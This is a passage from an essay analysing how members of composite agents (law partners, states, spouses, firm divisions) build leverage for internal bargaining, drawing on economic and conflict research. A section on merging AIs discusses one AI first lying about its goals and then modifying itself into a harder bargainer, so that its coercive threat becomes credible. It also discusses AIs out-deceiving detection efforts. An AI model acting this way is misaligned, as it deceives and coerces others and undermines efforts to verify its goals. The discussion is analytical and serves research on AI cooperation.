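Outside options also make the search for leverage more uneven. Suppose the law partners earn 100 together and split it equally, and the first has a job offer worth 30, which is too low to change the split. She can court clients like the one in the earlier example. Each costs her 10, adds 4 to the firm's income and adds 20 to what she could earn elsewhere. With one client, her alternative rises only to 50, so she still gets half of the firm's income and ends up 8 worse off. With two, she breaks even. With three, her alternative is worth 90 and the firm has to match it, so she ends up 10 better off after paying for all three. If the clients had counted toward her disagreement payoff, even the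 first would have been worth courting. A composite agent whose members can use their leverage only by leaving might therefore seek no outside resources for a long time and then acquire many at once.

### Effort spent inside is lost outside

The calculations above treat the cost of an outside resource as fixed, but members have limited time. If they spend it fighting one another, they have less left for pursuing outside resources, so rivalry might make the whole agent less expansionist.

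In Münster (2004), in *Simultaneous inter- and intra-group conflicts*, people in several equal groups divide their time between producing, fighting other groups and fighting members of their own. Everything they produce goes into one total. The groups' shares of it depend on external fighting, and each member's share of the group's part depends on internal fighting. Let *A* measure how strongly internal fighting affects the division within a group, and *B* how strongly external fighting affects the division between groups. With constant returns in production, *n* people in *G* groups divide their time between internal fighting, external fighting and production in the ratio

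$$A(n-G) \;:\; B(G-1) \;:\; 1$$

For two groups of two people, with *B* = 1, this gives the following results.

| Effect of internal fighting (*A*) | Internal fighting | External fighting | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 0 | 0% | 50% | 50% |

When members have nothing to gain from fighting one another, they spend twice as much time fighting outsiders as when internal fighting fully determines their shares. Settling the rivalry inside a group would therefore make the group more aggressive toward outsiders. Münster notes that evidence from real groups is much weaker for this effect than for the reverse effect, in which conflict with outsiders brings a group together.

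Münster and Staal (2011), in *War with Outsiders Makes Peace Inside*, reach the opposite result by changing the order of events. Each group first decides collectively how much each member must put into fighting outsiders. The members then divide what they have left between production and fighting one another. If they have enough left to fight over, any additional resources go entirely into internal fighting. The group can therefore put those resources into external fighting without producing less, and it gains a larger share of the total. In equilibrium, every group puts enough into fighting outsiders that its members don't fight one another.

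How much external fighting this takes depends on how tempting internal fighting would be. Suppose again that there are two groups of two, with output proportional to productive work, and let *a* measure how sharply internal fighting would affect the members' shares. As long as external fighting affects the groups' shares less sharply than this, by any margin, the groups spend nothing on it at *a* = 0.5, half of their resources at *a* = 1, and three quarters at *a* = 2. Münster and Staal find the same outcome when members decide individually how much to contribute, unless fighting would take up more than 80% of resources. In that case, internal fighting breaks out as well.

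This is a separate route from internal rivalry to external aggression. The members fight outsiders because it uses up resources they would otherwise waste competing with each other, not to gain leverage over one another.

The order of events alone doesn't explain the difference. *On the Relative Sequencing of Internal and External Rent-Seeking Contests* (Dasgupta and Gupta, 2024) compares different orders in a model where effort has a constant cost and members have no fixed budget. For two groups of two competing for a prize worth 1, its formulas give a total external effort of 1/8 if the groups fight each other first, 1/4 if both contests happen at once, and 1/2 if each group first holds an internal contest to choose a champion. Members who still have to fight over the prize afterwards value winning it less than a champion who would keep all of it, so they make less effort. Fighting outsiders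 first therefore produces the least external conflict in this model. In Münster and Staal's model, external effort comes out of a fixed budget and so prevents internal fighting, which gives the group another reason to make it.

Internal and external conflict can also rise together. In *Group Contests with Internal Conflict and Power Asymmetry*, group members fight one another more when they are closer in strength. They may also put more effort into the external contest if their contributions to it strongly complement each other.

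In Münster's two models, what a group wins outside goes to the group as a whole and doesn't strengthen any member's position inside. This is like promoting the firm's name, where *k* = 0. A partner who courts loyal clients, however, competes with her colleague by working outside, so she doesn't have to choose between the two. The finding that internal conflict reduces outside effort is therefore most convincing when the available resources are not portable. When they are portable, rivalry may increase both internal conflict and outside effort.

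### Paid work and education in marriage

Marriage offers a test of whether people acquire things outside a group to improve their fallback when bargaining within it. Education and work experience are highly portable, since a spouse keeps them after a divorce and can also use them while the couple is at odds.

*The bargaining family revisited* (Konrad and Lommerud, 2000) models a couple who each choose their education independently and later divide their time between tasks by Nash bargaining. If they fail to agree, they stay together but act uncooperatively. Both spouses may get too much education, and the problem can be even worse than if they never cooperated. A possible reason is that an extra degree is of little use to a spouse who will do much of the housework under the agreement, but would raise what that spouse could earn if cooperation failed, in which case *k* is greater than *v*.

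Changes to American divorce law provide evidence on what couples do. Between 1967 and 1978, 29 states began to allow unrestricted *unilateral divorce*, in which either spouse can end the marriage without the other's consent and without proving fault. Once either spouse could leave this way, being able to earn a good living alone became a more credible source of leverage.

Stevenson (2006), in *The Impact of Divorce Laws on Marriage-Specific Capital*, compared couples in their first two years of marriage in the 1970 and 1980 censuses. Studying only newlyweds keeps easier divorce from distorting the sample by ending bad marriages sooner. Newlyweds in states that adopted unilateral divorce differed from those in states whose law didn't change in the following ways.

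| Outcome for newlyweds | Change in likelihood |
|---|---|
| One spouse supports the other through school | about 10% lower |
| Both spouses work full-time | 8% higher |
| The wife is in the labor force | 5% higher |
| The couple has a child | about 6% lower |

The *v* and *k* model predicts this tilt. Someone who helps pay for a spouse's degree may share in the higher income, but the degree improves the other spouse's fallback. In the terms used above, *j* is large and *k* is zero. Paid work improves the worker's own fallback. Couples did more paid work and less to support each other's degrees. Stevenson considered whether couples would invest more in their marriage to bind themselves to it, but the investments fell, except for home ownership, where the effect depended on how the state divided property.

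Bargaining isn't the only explanation. If people expect marriages to be shorter, a wife may keep her job as insurance against divorce without ever using it to influence decisions at home. Only leverage would benefit her while the marriage lasts, so evidence on who gets what in lasting marriages would help to separate the two explanations. The new law may also have changed who got married, which Stevenson couldn't distinguish from a change in how couples behaved. And a woman may take a job because she has less power in her marriage, so her employment isn't clear evidence that she has more.

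*Yours, Mine, and Ours* (Voena, 2015) reports, however, that among couples who had been married longer, unilateral divorce was associated with higher household savings and lower employment among wives in states that divided property equally. In an earlier version of the paper, savings in these states rose about 20% more than in comparison states. Neither change looks like a search for leverage. If the spouses will divide their savings equally, each dollar saved adds the same amount to both fallbacks, so saving doesn't favor either spouse in bargaining. Voena interprets the fall in employment as part of a transfer toward wives who had the smaller share of household resources. A wife who can leave with half of the property already has a better fallback, and she may have less need to build one by working.

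If that is right, a member who is given a secure fallback may not need to search for one. But the evidence on women's employment is mixed. Stevenson's *Divorce Law and Women's Labor Supply* reports that unilateral divorce raised women's participation in paid work whatever the state's property rules. It also reports that earlier findings of an effect from property rules did not hold up under other statistical specifications. Employment also rose among unmarried women, who had no husband to bargain with. They may have been preparing for marriages in which they could less easily rely on a husband's income, or reasons that had little to do with bargaining may have raised employment in the states that adopted unilateral divorce.

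## Agreements not to compete, and why they fail

The two law partners who courted loyal clients each ended up 6 worse off than if neither had done so. They could have foreseen this, so why didn't they agree at the outset to leave such clients alone? Spending on leverage reduces the total that members can share, so they would all have more if they skipped it and divided the larger total in the same proportions. Members who could make any binding agreement would agree to this, and the composite agent they form would never acquire outside resources to gain leverage in internal bargaining.

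This holds for unequal members too. Suppose only the first partner can court a client. She would gain 2, and the other partner would lose 8. If he pays her 5 to refrain, both are 3 better off than if she had gone ahead. Her ability to compete earns her some money, but the firm doesn't take on the client.

The reasoning comes from the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that people who can bargain freely and without cost will reach an efficient outcome whatever rights they start with. The political version is that parties who can bargain this way will agree on efficient policies no matter who has the bargaining power, and that power affects only who gets how much.

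A composite agent of this kind might still expand, because it would acquire anything worth more to the group than what the group gave up to get it. Partners who could bind each other would both promote the firm's name, which neither did when they acted separately. Full commitment removes the bias toward portable resources, but it may also make the agent grow faster.

Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, applies the same reasoning to states. A common explanation of war is that a declining state attacks while it still can. Chadefaux asks why the rising state doesn't prevent this by giving up some of its future strength. In the model, two states divide a territory in each of two periods, and they can also bargain over the resources that would decide a later war. They never fight, however large the shift in power would otherwise have been.

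States do sometimes bargain over power directly. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the fleets of five countries and led to the destruction of 15 existing warships and 11 unfinished ones. Chadefaux thinks such restraint is more common than it looks, because a state that expects to alarm its rivals may never start building.

The objection therefore succeeds if members can bind one another. In *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?*, Acemoglu argues that holders of political power can't, because no outside agency can force them to keep their promises. *The Political Coase Theorem* describes a laboratory test in which more opportunities for commitment led to better joint outcomes, even when players had to redistribute political power to use them. Law partners can go to court, but the members of a state or a mind may have nobody to enforce their agreements.

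### Vetoes, pools and fixed shares

Members could give one another a veto over acquisitions. The second partner would then block the client who leaves the first partner 2 better off and him 8 worse off. But he would also block some clients who are good for the firm. Suppose a client costs the first partner 10 to win, adds 14 to the firm's income and would be worth 20 to her after a break-up. She would gain 7 and he would lose 3, so he would consent only if she paid him at least 3. A veto therefore works well only if members can compensate one another, which may not be possible when the members are two conflicting wishes.

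A veto also needs a sanction that its holder is willing to use. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, studies two states whose chances in a war depend on how much territory they hold. In each round, one state chooses a new division of the territory, and the other must accept it or go to war. War would hurt the other state more than a small loss would, so the first state can take a little at a time.

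For example, suppose a state's chance of winning a war equals its share of the territory, a war would cost each state one round's income from the whole territory, and both value the next round at 90% of the present one. If the states start with half each, the first state takes another 1% of the territory every round, and the second has nothing left after about 50 rounds. If territory had no effect on military strength, the first state would take 10% at once and then stop. The second state resists large demands because it fears becoming weaker, but it still loses all its territory through a long series of small ones.

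If extra territory has only a small effect on a state's chances, the states tend to settle near an equal division, but if the effect is large, the state that starts out weaker loses nearly everything. A group member is in a similar position if its only response to a forbidden acquisition is to break up the group. The danger is greatest when each acquisition makes the next one much easier.

Fearon conjectures that if both sides must consent to any change, a division will last as long as neither side would rather fight than live with it. For this to work, each side must be able to block a change without fighting, as when a bank won't release a firm's money without both partners' signatures.

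Members could instead pool what they acquire, so that nobody can leave with it. Chadefaux gives the example of the European Coal and Steel Community, which France, West Germany and four other countries founded by treaty in 1951. It placed two industries essential to war under a common High Authority. The Authority could fine members but couldn't physically compel them to obey, though its monitoring would have given early warning if a country had begun to divert coal and steel to rearmament. The founders also wanted the economic benefits of a common market, so the case doesn't show that countries will pool resources for security alone.

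Pooling removes the reason to court a client for leverage. If the partners serve each client together, so that he would be worth 10 to either of them after a break-up, he improves both partners' fallbacks equally and gives neither an advantage. The partner who courted him would get half of the 4 he adds to the firm's income but bear the whole cost of 10. Pooling the proceeds still wouldn't get either partner to promote the firm's name, though. To do that, they would have to pool their costs too, which would require knowing how much effort each had really made.

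Members can't pool some resources, such as experience, morale or skill in court. Chadefaux considers this less serious than it appears, because these qualities mostly make material resources more valuable. A more skilled member could hold fewer material resources to offset the advantage. This would be harder in a group whose members have little besides their skills.

The partners could also fix their shares of the total in advance. Fixing only the bargaining weights in Nash's rule isn't enough, because the partners' fallbacks still affect the division.

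Partners who agree to fixed shares may still rewrite the contract. If the first partner could earn 60 alone and the second only 20, he would give her more than half to keep her from leaving. Fixed shares therefore make a disagreement payoff work like an outside option. They remove the incentive to make small improvements to what a partner could earn alone, but may leave the incentive to make very large ones.

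### Hidden preparation and early starts

These agreements are hard to enforce when members can prepare in secret. Suppose the partners agree not to court loyal clients, and a partner who breaks the agreement has a one in ten chance of getting caught. She gains 2 by courting a client, whatever the other partner does, so the fine must exceed 20 to deter her. If nobody can distinguish courting from ordinary good service, a fine that large will also discourage good service.

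*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) examines this problem in states that choose whether to build up their military power. If rivals can see the decision perfectly, the threat of a preventive war deters a large build-up, and peace prevails. If rivals may not notice, a state is tempted to finish a build-up before they find out. Knowing this, the rivals may attack without conclusive evidence of a build-up. Secrecy can therefore break up a group even when every member has kept the agreement.

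Secret leverage is of little use in bargaining, because the other members respond only to what they know about. A partner who has built up a list of loyal clients must eventually reveal it, but by then the firm may lose those clients if it punishes her.

A member whose leverage the others doubt may also have to prove it. In *Long Wars* (Baliga and Sjostrom 2026), a militarily strong player insists on a large share of a resource, but the opponent concedes it only after a war long enough to make the claim of strength believable. A group whose members hide their leverage may therefore lose more than the resources they used to build it, because agreement is delayed.

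Members may also build leverage before any agreement exists to stop them. The terms of an agreement not to compete depend on what would happen without one, as when the second partner paid the first partner 5 to leave a client alone. A member who expects to negotiate such an agreement therefore has a reason to become a more dangerous competitor first.

An expected freeze can make this worse. Suppose a loyal client would bring the first partner an extra 10 a year until the second partner found a similar one. That would take him a year, so she would gain 10. If she expected an agreement to freeze their positions for ten years, she could expect to gain 100 by winning the client just beforehand. The partners could avoid this by basing the agreement on their positions at an earlier date, before either expected it. They would need reliable records from that time, and a partner who had since become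 much stronger might refuse.

### When the agreement itself shifts power

An agreement can also fail because carrying it out would make one member stronger. Suppose the partners' firm earns 100 a year. If they fought over it, the winner would keep the firm, but the damage would permanently reduce its income to 80. Each has an even chance of winning, so each can expect an average of 40 a year from a fight.

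To stop competing for clients, they consider having the second partner handle all client contact. After a year, the clients would know her much better, and her chance of winning would rise to 80%. A fight would then be worth 64 a year to her, so she would accept no less than that. This would leave the first partner at most 36 a year, which is less than the 40 he can get by fighting now.

Even if she offered him the firm's entire first-year income as compensation, he would do better by fighting at once if he values next year's income at more than about 94% of this year's. Both would prefer an agreement to take 50 each indefinitely, but she can't bind herself to accept 50 once she could get 64 by fighting.

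Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, derives a general condition for this kind of failure. If the bargainers are patient, agreement breaks down when

$$\Delta(1-d) > d$$

where Δ is the increase in one side's chance of winning and *d* is the fraction of the total that a fight destroys. The left side is the shift in power, and the right side is the surplus from not fighting. In the example, the shift is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, which is more than 0.2. If the second partner's chance rose only to 70%, the shift would be 0.16, and she could credibly leave the first partner 44 a year. A more destructive fight also makes an agreement easier to sustain, because both sides have more to lose from a breakdown.

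When a country's power grows for reasons that nobody controls, its rival can't keep things as they are, and the result may be war. The first partner can keep things as they are by refusing to hand over the clients, and the partners then go on competing. A smaller shift in power could be enough to make him refuse, because he will compare the proposal with continued competition as well as with a fight.

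In Fearon's model, two states can avoid war even though each concession weakens the state that makes it, as long as power changes smoothly with territory. A state may prefer to fight if a small concession, such as giving up its side of an easily defended river, would cause a sudden shift in power. The same could happen in a firm if one client brought in most of the income.

Powell explains that the advantage of acting first creates a similar problem, because a member that stops to negotiate gives the others a chance to act. Suppose whichever partner starts the fight has a 65% chance of winning. Each could then expect 52 a year from starting it. Those amounts total 104, but the firm earns only 100, so no division would make both partners willing to wait.

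Under Chadefaux's remedy, the second partner could take over the clients but offset the shift by giving the first partner sole control of the firm's office and files, so that each still had an even chance of winning. But some sources of power can't be divided, such as a state's first nuclear weapon. In other cases, a member would have to give up what it wants. Chadefaux doubts, for example, that China would reduce its economic growth just to reassure its neighbors.

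Differences in patience can also prevent an agreement when the things members want make them stronger. A member that is losing power and cares about the future needs a large concession now. If the rising member cares little about the future, it won't give up much today in return for benefits later. A person's conflicting wishes could easily differ in this way, such as the wish to have fun tonight and the wish to be productive tomorrow.

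### Merging into a single agent

Members could avoid later renegotiation by merging into a new agent with one utility function, which would leave no members to compete. Richard Ngo, who thinks of agents as coalitions of subagents, has debated this possibility with readers.

One reader argued that two merging AIs would have to reach an efficient outcome, meaning one that couldn't be improved for either AI without hurting the other. Otherwise they would choose a better merger. They might bargain over which efficient outcome to choose. They would reach it by building an agent that maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities, sometimes after a coin toss.

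Ngo had pointed out a difficulty with such sums. If Alice and Bob each want only cake and value every slice equally, whoever has the larger weight gets all of it, just as the larger part of Garrabrant's person got all of that person's time. With equal weights, the merged agent doesn't care who gets the cake. Alice and Bob could toss a coin to decide whose interests come first, but the loser would have a strong incentive to go back on the deal.

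The reader replied that the agent could toss the coin as soon as it came into existence and then pursue the chosen goal forever. This would give Alice and Bob the same expected utility as dividing the cake. It solves the problem if neither of them keeps enough power to undo the result.

Ngo's main objection is about trust. When spouses each make some of the decisions in a marriage, their choices may conflict. It would be more efficient for one spouse to make every decision while taking the other's wishes into account, but the other couldn't ensure that their wishes would continue to count. Ngo therefore expects members to keep some power of their own and accept the inefficiency, as countries accept the drawbacks of democratic competition. That power also allows members to keep competing for leverage.

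Another reader brought up a proposal by Tim Freeman that might make a dictator unnecessary. Two AIs that want to merge could jointly monitor the construction of a replacement for one of them and check that it runs the agreed code. The original would then hand over its resources and shut down. Ngo answered that this works only if the code contains an explicit utility function, because watching the construction of a neural network that nobody can interpret doesn't reveal its goals.

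Even with readable code, a member might change itself before the merger. In Ngo's example, an AI demands more cake, saying it gets very angry without it. This may begin as a lie, but the AI can use the monitored construction to become an agent that really does get angry. If the new agent will refuse anything less than seven of ten slices, the other AI is better off taking three than getting none. The first AI has used a procedure meant to guarantee honesty to make its threat credible, and it gains much as the law partner did by developing a taste for revenge.

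The reader suggested basing the merger on each AI's original goals, using records of how it was trained, much as a freeze could be based on positions from an earlier date. A superintelligent AI might also make a good guess at the other's real goals. Ngo was doubtful, because an equally intelligent AI could put as much effort into deception as the other puts into detecting it. An AI's behavior from when it was less capable might help, but a sincere change of goals is hard to distinguish from better concealment.

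Another suggestion was that AIs might learn to verifiably reveal their internal workings to one another, which would give them reason to give up deception together. If this became possible early enough, it would answer much of Ngo's objection. But this alone would not stop an AI from making itself a harder bargainer beforehand and then honestly revealing its new goals.

The same reader worries that agents with simple goals will form coalitions more easily, which would push others to simplify their own goals before they understand them. Ngo agrees that agents merge more easily when others can readily understand their goals, and compares this to royal marriages that united countries by satisfying their rulers. But Ngo is more optimistic, partly because most existing agents wouldn't want their goals greatly simplified and so share a reason to limit the competition to simplify.

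### Making failure less costly

If two AIs each commit to demanding seven slices before learning what the other has done, neither gets any cake. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies how to prevent conflict between powerful AIs, proposes *safe Pareto improvements* to limit the damage from such failures. These are changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with.

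For example, two parties who would otherwise fight over a territory could agree to hold a lottery in which each has the same chance of winning it as in a war. They would still make the same demands beforehand, but nobody would destroy anything if the talks failed. A *surrogate goal* has a similar purpose. An agent gives its successor a new goal that the successor cares about slightly more than the original one, so that others will threaten the new goal instead. The successor concedes as much as before, but what the agent originally cared about is safer if someone carries out a threat.

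Neither method is meant to change bargaining power, so the incentive to build leverage remains and may even grow. In the earlier model of spending on guns, two members had 100 units each, and a fight destroyed half of whatever they hadn't spent. Suppose their talks fail a fifth of the time. The table compares a real fight with a lottery with the same odds.

| What happens when talks fail | Guns per member | What each member ends up with, on average |
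|---|---|---|
| A real fight | 35.7 | 57.9 |
| A lottery, with demands as before | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| A lottery, with demands based on its full value | 50 | 50 |

With a lottery and unchanged demands, members spend slightly more on guns because the winner now gets the whole pool instead of half. They are still better off than with a real fight. In the last case, each member also raises its demands because failure has become less harmful. The division then depends more on the odds, and members buy so many more guns that the lottery leaves them worse off.

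The Center on Long-Term Risk discusses two conditions for preventing higher demands. Under *participation independence*, an agent demands what it would if the other side hadn't joined the scheme. Under *foreknowledge independence*, it demands what it would have demanded had it known in advance that the other side wouldn't join. An agent that asks for 60% whether or not the other side joins, but would have asked for only 50% had it known the other side wouldn't, meets the first condition and fails the second. Both conditions cover only demands, so an agent could meet them and still put more resources into improving its odds before the talks began.

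Agents also need a reason to join. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* describes strategies that each agent would choose for itself if all of them commit independently, can verify one another's commitments, and don't expect others to bargain harder against agents who join. These strategies guarantee each agent at least as much as it would get from the efficient outcome it likes least. This rules out a war that is worse for everyone than giving in. But giving in completely may leave an agent with very little, so it still has a reason to seek more leverage.

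## Divisions and managers within firms

Large companies resemble composite agents in that their divisions have different goals and negotiate over a shared budget. *Opening the Black Box* (Glaser, Lopez-de-Silanes and Sautner, 2010) describes a conglomerate with more than 100,000 employees and twenty business units. Each year, the unit heads negotiated with their superiors from January to November over what each unit could invest the following year. The units couldn't borrow or issue shares themselves, so their growth depended on these talks.

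But a division manager is in a weaker position than a law partner. The firm may break up if a partner refuses to cooperate, whereas if a division manager refuses, headquarters keeps the factories and the brand and can give her job to someone else. It can also move her budget to another division or sell hers. Her leverage comes mainly from how good a job she could get elsewhere and how much the company would lose by replacing her. Managers do leave. Of the 43 people who ran units in the conglomerate between 2002 and 2006, fewer than half still worked there when Glaser and colleagues wrote their paper.

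In practice, headquarters can't use its authority freely. *The Economics of Capital Allocation in Firms* (Hoang, Gatzer and Ruckes, 2024) reports a 2010 survey of the chief financial officers of 115 diversified companies in Western Europe. Of those who answered the question, 71% agreed that division managers knew more about their own businesses than headquarters did. On average, about 40% of capital spending didn't need headquarters' explicit approval.

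### Lobbying headquarters

A manager who can't threaten headquarters can still try to persuade it. Economists call the resulting waste *influence costs*. Suppose a division's prospects are worth 50, but its manager can make them look like 60 by spending a month on presentations. If headquarters knows that every manager does this, it subtracts 10 from whatever it sees. The presentations don't mislead headquarters, but a division whose manager skipped them would seem to be worth only 40. So every manager loses a month, and the budgets are the same as they would have been without the lobbying.

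Meyer, Milgrom and Roberts (1992), in *Organizational Prospects, Influence Costs, and Ownership Changes*, argue that the prospect of decline and layoffs creates influence costs in companies with several units that would be smaller or absent in a company with a single focus. They use this to explain why companies tend to sell units that perform poorly, and why the buyers are often already in a related business. Scharfstein and Stein (2000) point out in *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets* that lobbying in this model doesn't lead to bad investments. The only loss is the time and effort that managers spend trying to stop headquarters from shrinking their divisions.

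Fulghieri and Hodrick (2006) model a division manager who entrenches herself to make a sale of her division less likely, because a sale would leave her personally worse off.

Unlike building leverage, lobbying changes what headquarters believes without changing the manager's fallback position. It is also easier to discourage, because headquarters can commit to fixed rules. Michael Powell, in *An Influence-cost Model of Organizational Practices and Firm Boundaries*, finds that rigid practices that otherwise look inefficient can be worth having because they discourage lobbying. However, a fixed rule does not reduce the leverage of a manager who has a better offer from another company.

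### Job offers and capital budgets

Scharfstein and Stein model such managers in a company with two divisions. Each manager divides a fixed amount of time between running the division and *rent-seeking*, which is unproductive activity that improves the manager's bargaining position. In the main version, managers polish their resumés by attending industry conferences and accepting needless speaking engagements. This improves their outside options, and the chief executive later has to offer each manager enough to stay.

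A manager who stays receives a wage and the private benefit of running a division, which grows with the division's output. The chief executive makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, so, as under the outside option principle, an outside job offer matters only if it is worth more than this private benefit. Managers of weak divisions do more rent-seeking. The manager of a strong division gets so much from staying that an ordinary job offer wouldn't tempt her. She would also lose more by neglecting her work, because each hour of it produces more.

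Scharfstein and Stein's main result is that the chief executive may prefer to compensate the weak division's manager with extra capital for the division rather than a higher wage. Suppose the company has 100 to invest. The weak division produces 30 times the square root of its capital, and the strong one produces 40 times the square root of its own. Each manager enjoys a private benefit worth 10% of their division's output, and the chief executive enjoys one worth 10% of total output. The weak division's manager has obtained a job offer worth 24.

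| Capital for the weak and strong divisions | Output of each | Total output | Managers' private benefits | Chief executive's private benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 and 64 | 180 and 320 | 500 | 18 and 32 | 50 |
| 64 and 36 | 240 and 240 | 480 | 24 and 24 | 48 |

The first row splits the capital most productively, but it leaves the weak division's manager 6 short of his offer. The chief executive can pay him 6 in cash or switch to the second row, where he stays for no extra pay. The strong division's manager loses 8 from the switch but stays too, because she has no better offer. The switch lowers the company's output by 20, but it costs the chief executive only 2 because outside investors bear most of the loss. The chief executive will switch if she can spend the unused cash on other things she wants, such as travel.

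The result requires divisions of unequal strength. If both managers had offers good enough to tempt them away, the chief executive would have to compensate the strong division's manager in cash for any capital taken from it, and would gain nothing by moving the capital. The result also requires a chief executive who cares little about output. One who bore the full cost of the lost output would pay almost entirely in cash.

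Two managers of moderately productive divisions can both end up collecting job offers, even though both would prefer that neither did. Each would concentrate on her work if she expected a fair budget, but if she expects her colleague to collect offers and get some of her capital, she does better by collecting offers herself. Both outcomes can be equilibria. Splitting the company in two would end this rent-seeking, because neither manager could then lose capital to the other. It wouldn't stop the manager of a very weak division from looking for offers, though his employer would have to respond with cash.

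Scharfstein and Stein also consider a "scorched earth" version, in which managers make themselves hard to replace, for example by keeping accounts that nobody else can follow. This resembles the law partner's threat of sabotage. The tactic works only if managers get part of the surplus from staying, because a manager who gets only her outside option gains nothing by making her departure more damaging to the company.

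### Projects that serve one division

*The Cost of Diversity* (Rajan, Servaes and Zingales, 2000) attributes similar transfers of capital to managers' choice of projects. Each of two divisions chooses between a project that benefits the whole company if both cooperate and one that mainly benefits itself. A National Bureau of Economic Research summary of the research, *The Diversification Discount and Inefficient Investment* (1998), gives the example of Gucci handbags and perfume. Both lines profit if both maintain the brand's reputation for quality, but either could raise its own profits by letting quality slip.

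Suppose a fashion house gives 35 units of capital to handbags, which earn 2 per unit, and 5 units to perfume, which earns 1 per unit. The company earns 75. If the perfume manager sold a lower-quality product under the same name, perfume would earn 8 instead of 5, but handbags would lose 30. Headquarters can't monitor quality well enough to prevent this, but it can move 5 units of capital from handbags to perfume. Perfume then earns 10 by maintaining quality, and if lowering quality would still earn only 8, its manager cooperates. The company earns 70, which is less than 75 but more than the 48 it would earn with the lower-quality perfume.

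In this case headquarters moves capital to the less productive division to benefit the company, whereas the chief executive in Scharfstein and Stein's model does so to benefit herself. Rajan and colleagues predict such transfers when divisions differ greatly in their resources and opportunities. When divisions are similar, they predict that capital flows toward the better opportunities.

The NBER summary suggests that managers might like the less cooperative project because it may make them more visible outside the company and so raise their value on the job market. Like the loyal client, such a project is worth more to the manager if she leaves (*k*) than to the company while she stays (*v*), and here *v* may even be negative.

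People in a firm can have power over resources they don't own. When Maurice Saatchi left the advertising agency he had co-founded, many senior executives and some important clients went with him. Rajan and Zingales (1998), in *Power in a Theory of the Firm*, argue that a firm can give its members power by controlling their access to critical resources, such as an important client or machine. Access can motivate people better than ownership does, because the power it brings depends more on making the right investment. An employee allowed to use a machine gains little power unless they learn its peculiarities and become hard to replace. Owning the machine would give them power even if they learned nothing, and ownership can also discourage people from specializing.

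Skill with one company's machine may be worth little to another company, so it gives an employee leverage only while she stays. She therefore has a reason to focus on her position within the firm. She can more easily take client relationships with her if she leaves.

### Do divided companies invest badly?

Rajan and colleagues tested their predictions on American companies from 1979 to 1993, using 108,050 yearly observations of business segments. Companies with more varied investment opportunities misallocated more of their funds, and investors valued them less. On average, diversified companies were worth 9.6% less than comparable single-business companies, a gap economists call the *diversification discount*, though some were worth more.

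Scharfstein's *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets II* finds that, in a sample of conglomerates, a division's investment depended very little on how good the opportunities in its industry were. The link was even weaker where top managers owned little of the company's stock, as Scharfstein and Stein's model predicts. The model of Rajan and colleagues doesn't predict this, because it assumes headquarters acts in the owners' interest.

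But the discount may reflect which companies diversify. A company in a declining industry may already trade 10% below its competitors when it buys a business in another industry. The combined company would then trade at a discount even if its managers never competed for capital. Campa and Kedia challenged some of the evidence for the discount, and Villalonga described problems with the figures companies publish about their divisions. Judith Chevalier objected similarly to the evidence on investment, arguing that conglomerate divisions may differ from independent companies in ways researchers can't observe.

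One reply to Chevalier is to compare the same division before and after it leaves a conglomerate. Scharfstein and Stein report that Gertner, Powers and Scharfstein did this and found that a division's investment responded much less to opportunities while it was still in the conglomerate. This rules out permanent differences between divisions as the explanation, but it doesn't show that rivalry is the cause, because a division that becomes independent also gets direct access to investors and often a new way of paying its managers.

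Even when diversification causes a discount, misallocation need not be the reason. In Brusco and Panunzi's *Reallocation of Corporate Resources and Managerial Incentives in Internal Capital Markets*, headquarters always moves money to its best use, but managers who expect to lose the money their divisions earn have less reason to earn it, which makes the company worth less. Moving money between divisions also has benefits. Matvos and Seru, in *Resource Allocation within Firms and Financial Market Dislocation*, find that American conglomerates shifted resources between industries when financial markets were under stress, and that this partly made up for the markets' failure to do so.

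Hoang and colleagues avoid some of these difficulties by surveying the people who allocate the money. Of the financial officers, 84% said they at least sometimes moved funds to divisions with better opportunities. 47% said they at least sometimes spread money more evenly than financial criteria would suggest, though only 12% said they did so often or always. Companies that moved funds to better opportunities were more likely to even out their budgets (52%, compared with 22% of the others), so the same headquarters often does both.

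The financial officers' reasons for evening out budgets give only limited support to theories of rivalry. Most respondents (56%) agreed that division managers tried to influence how headquarters allocated capital. But when Hoang and colleagues asked those who evened out budgets why they did it, the reason that stood out was that people see a division's budget as a sign of its future, so a sharp cut may discourage its managers and worry its customers. About 30% didn't consider any of the proposed theories very important. Financial officers may be reluctant to admit giving in to pressure, even in an anonymous survey, and only 11.6% of those invited took part.

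### What happens when cash arrives

Glaser and colleagues had a closer view of the conglomerate they studied, because they could see both its budgets and its actual spending. They measured each unit head's power in six ways. One index combined years at the company, years in senior posts and time spent working alongside future board members. Other measures covered similarity to the chief executive, such as having attended the same university, and how much the manager networked. The networking measures came from a survey that 20 of the 43 managers answered.

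Power had no detectable effect on the budgets. Units with better prospects for growth and profit received more, as they should have. Glaser and colleagues attribute this to the formal planning process, in which every unit used standardized forms, and a central department scheduled and checked the negotiations.

The company also received eight large sums that the units hadn't included in their plans, from selling stakes in other businesses. In a quarter with an average windfall of €938 million, investment rose by about 41% overall. But investment rose by only 2% where the manager's career index was at the 25th percentile, compared with 39% at the 75th percentile. The other five indices gave similar or larger differences.

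Managers had prepared for windfalls. Units invested less than their approved budgets 83% of the time, so they usually had room to spend more when cash arrived. Approval also became easier to get. Managers explained in interviews that the company didn't want to accumulate cash that might attract activist shareholders, and that any windfall money one unit left unspent would probably go to another.

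Glaser and colleagues doubt that the powerful managers were just better at their jobs, because power predicted neither larger budgets nor faster sales growth, and the result held up when they accounted for elite degrees and outside directorships. The published version, *Opening the black box* (2013), also reports that the powerful managers overinvested and that their units later performed worse.

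This is good evidence that influence matters when an organization has to divide money without a settled procedure, though it comes from a single company. It is weaker evidence for the share formula, because long service and a shared university don't necessarily improve what a manager could get elsewhere. A long career in one company may even make it harder to leave. Executives may also have just trusted people they knew.

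### Growth or misallocation?

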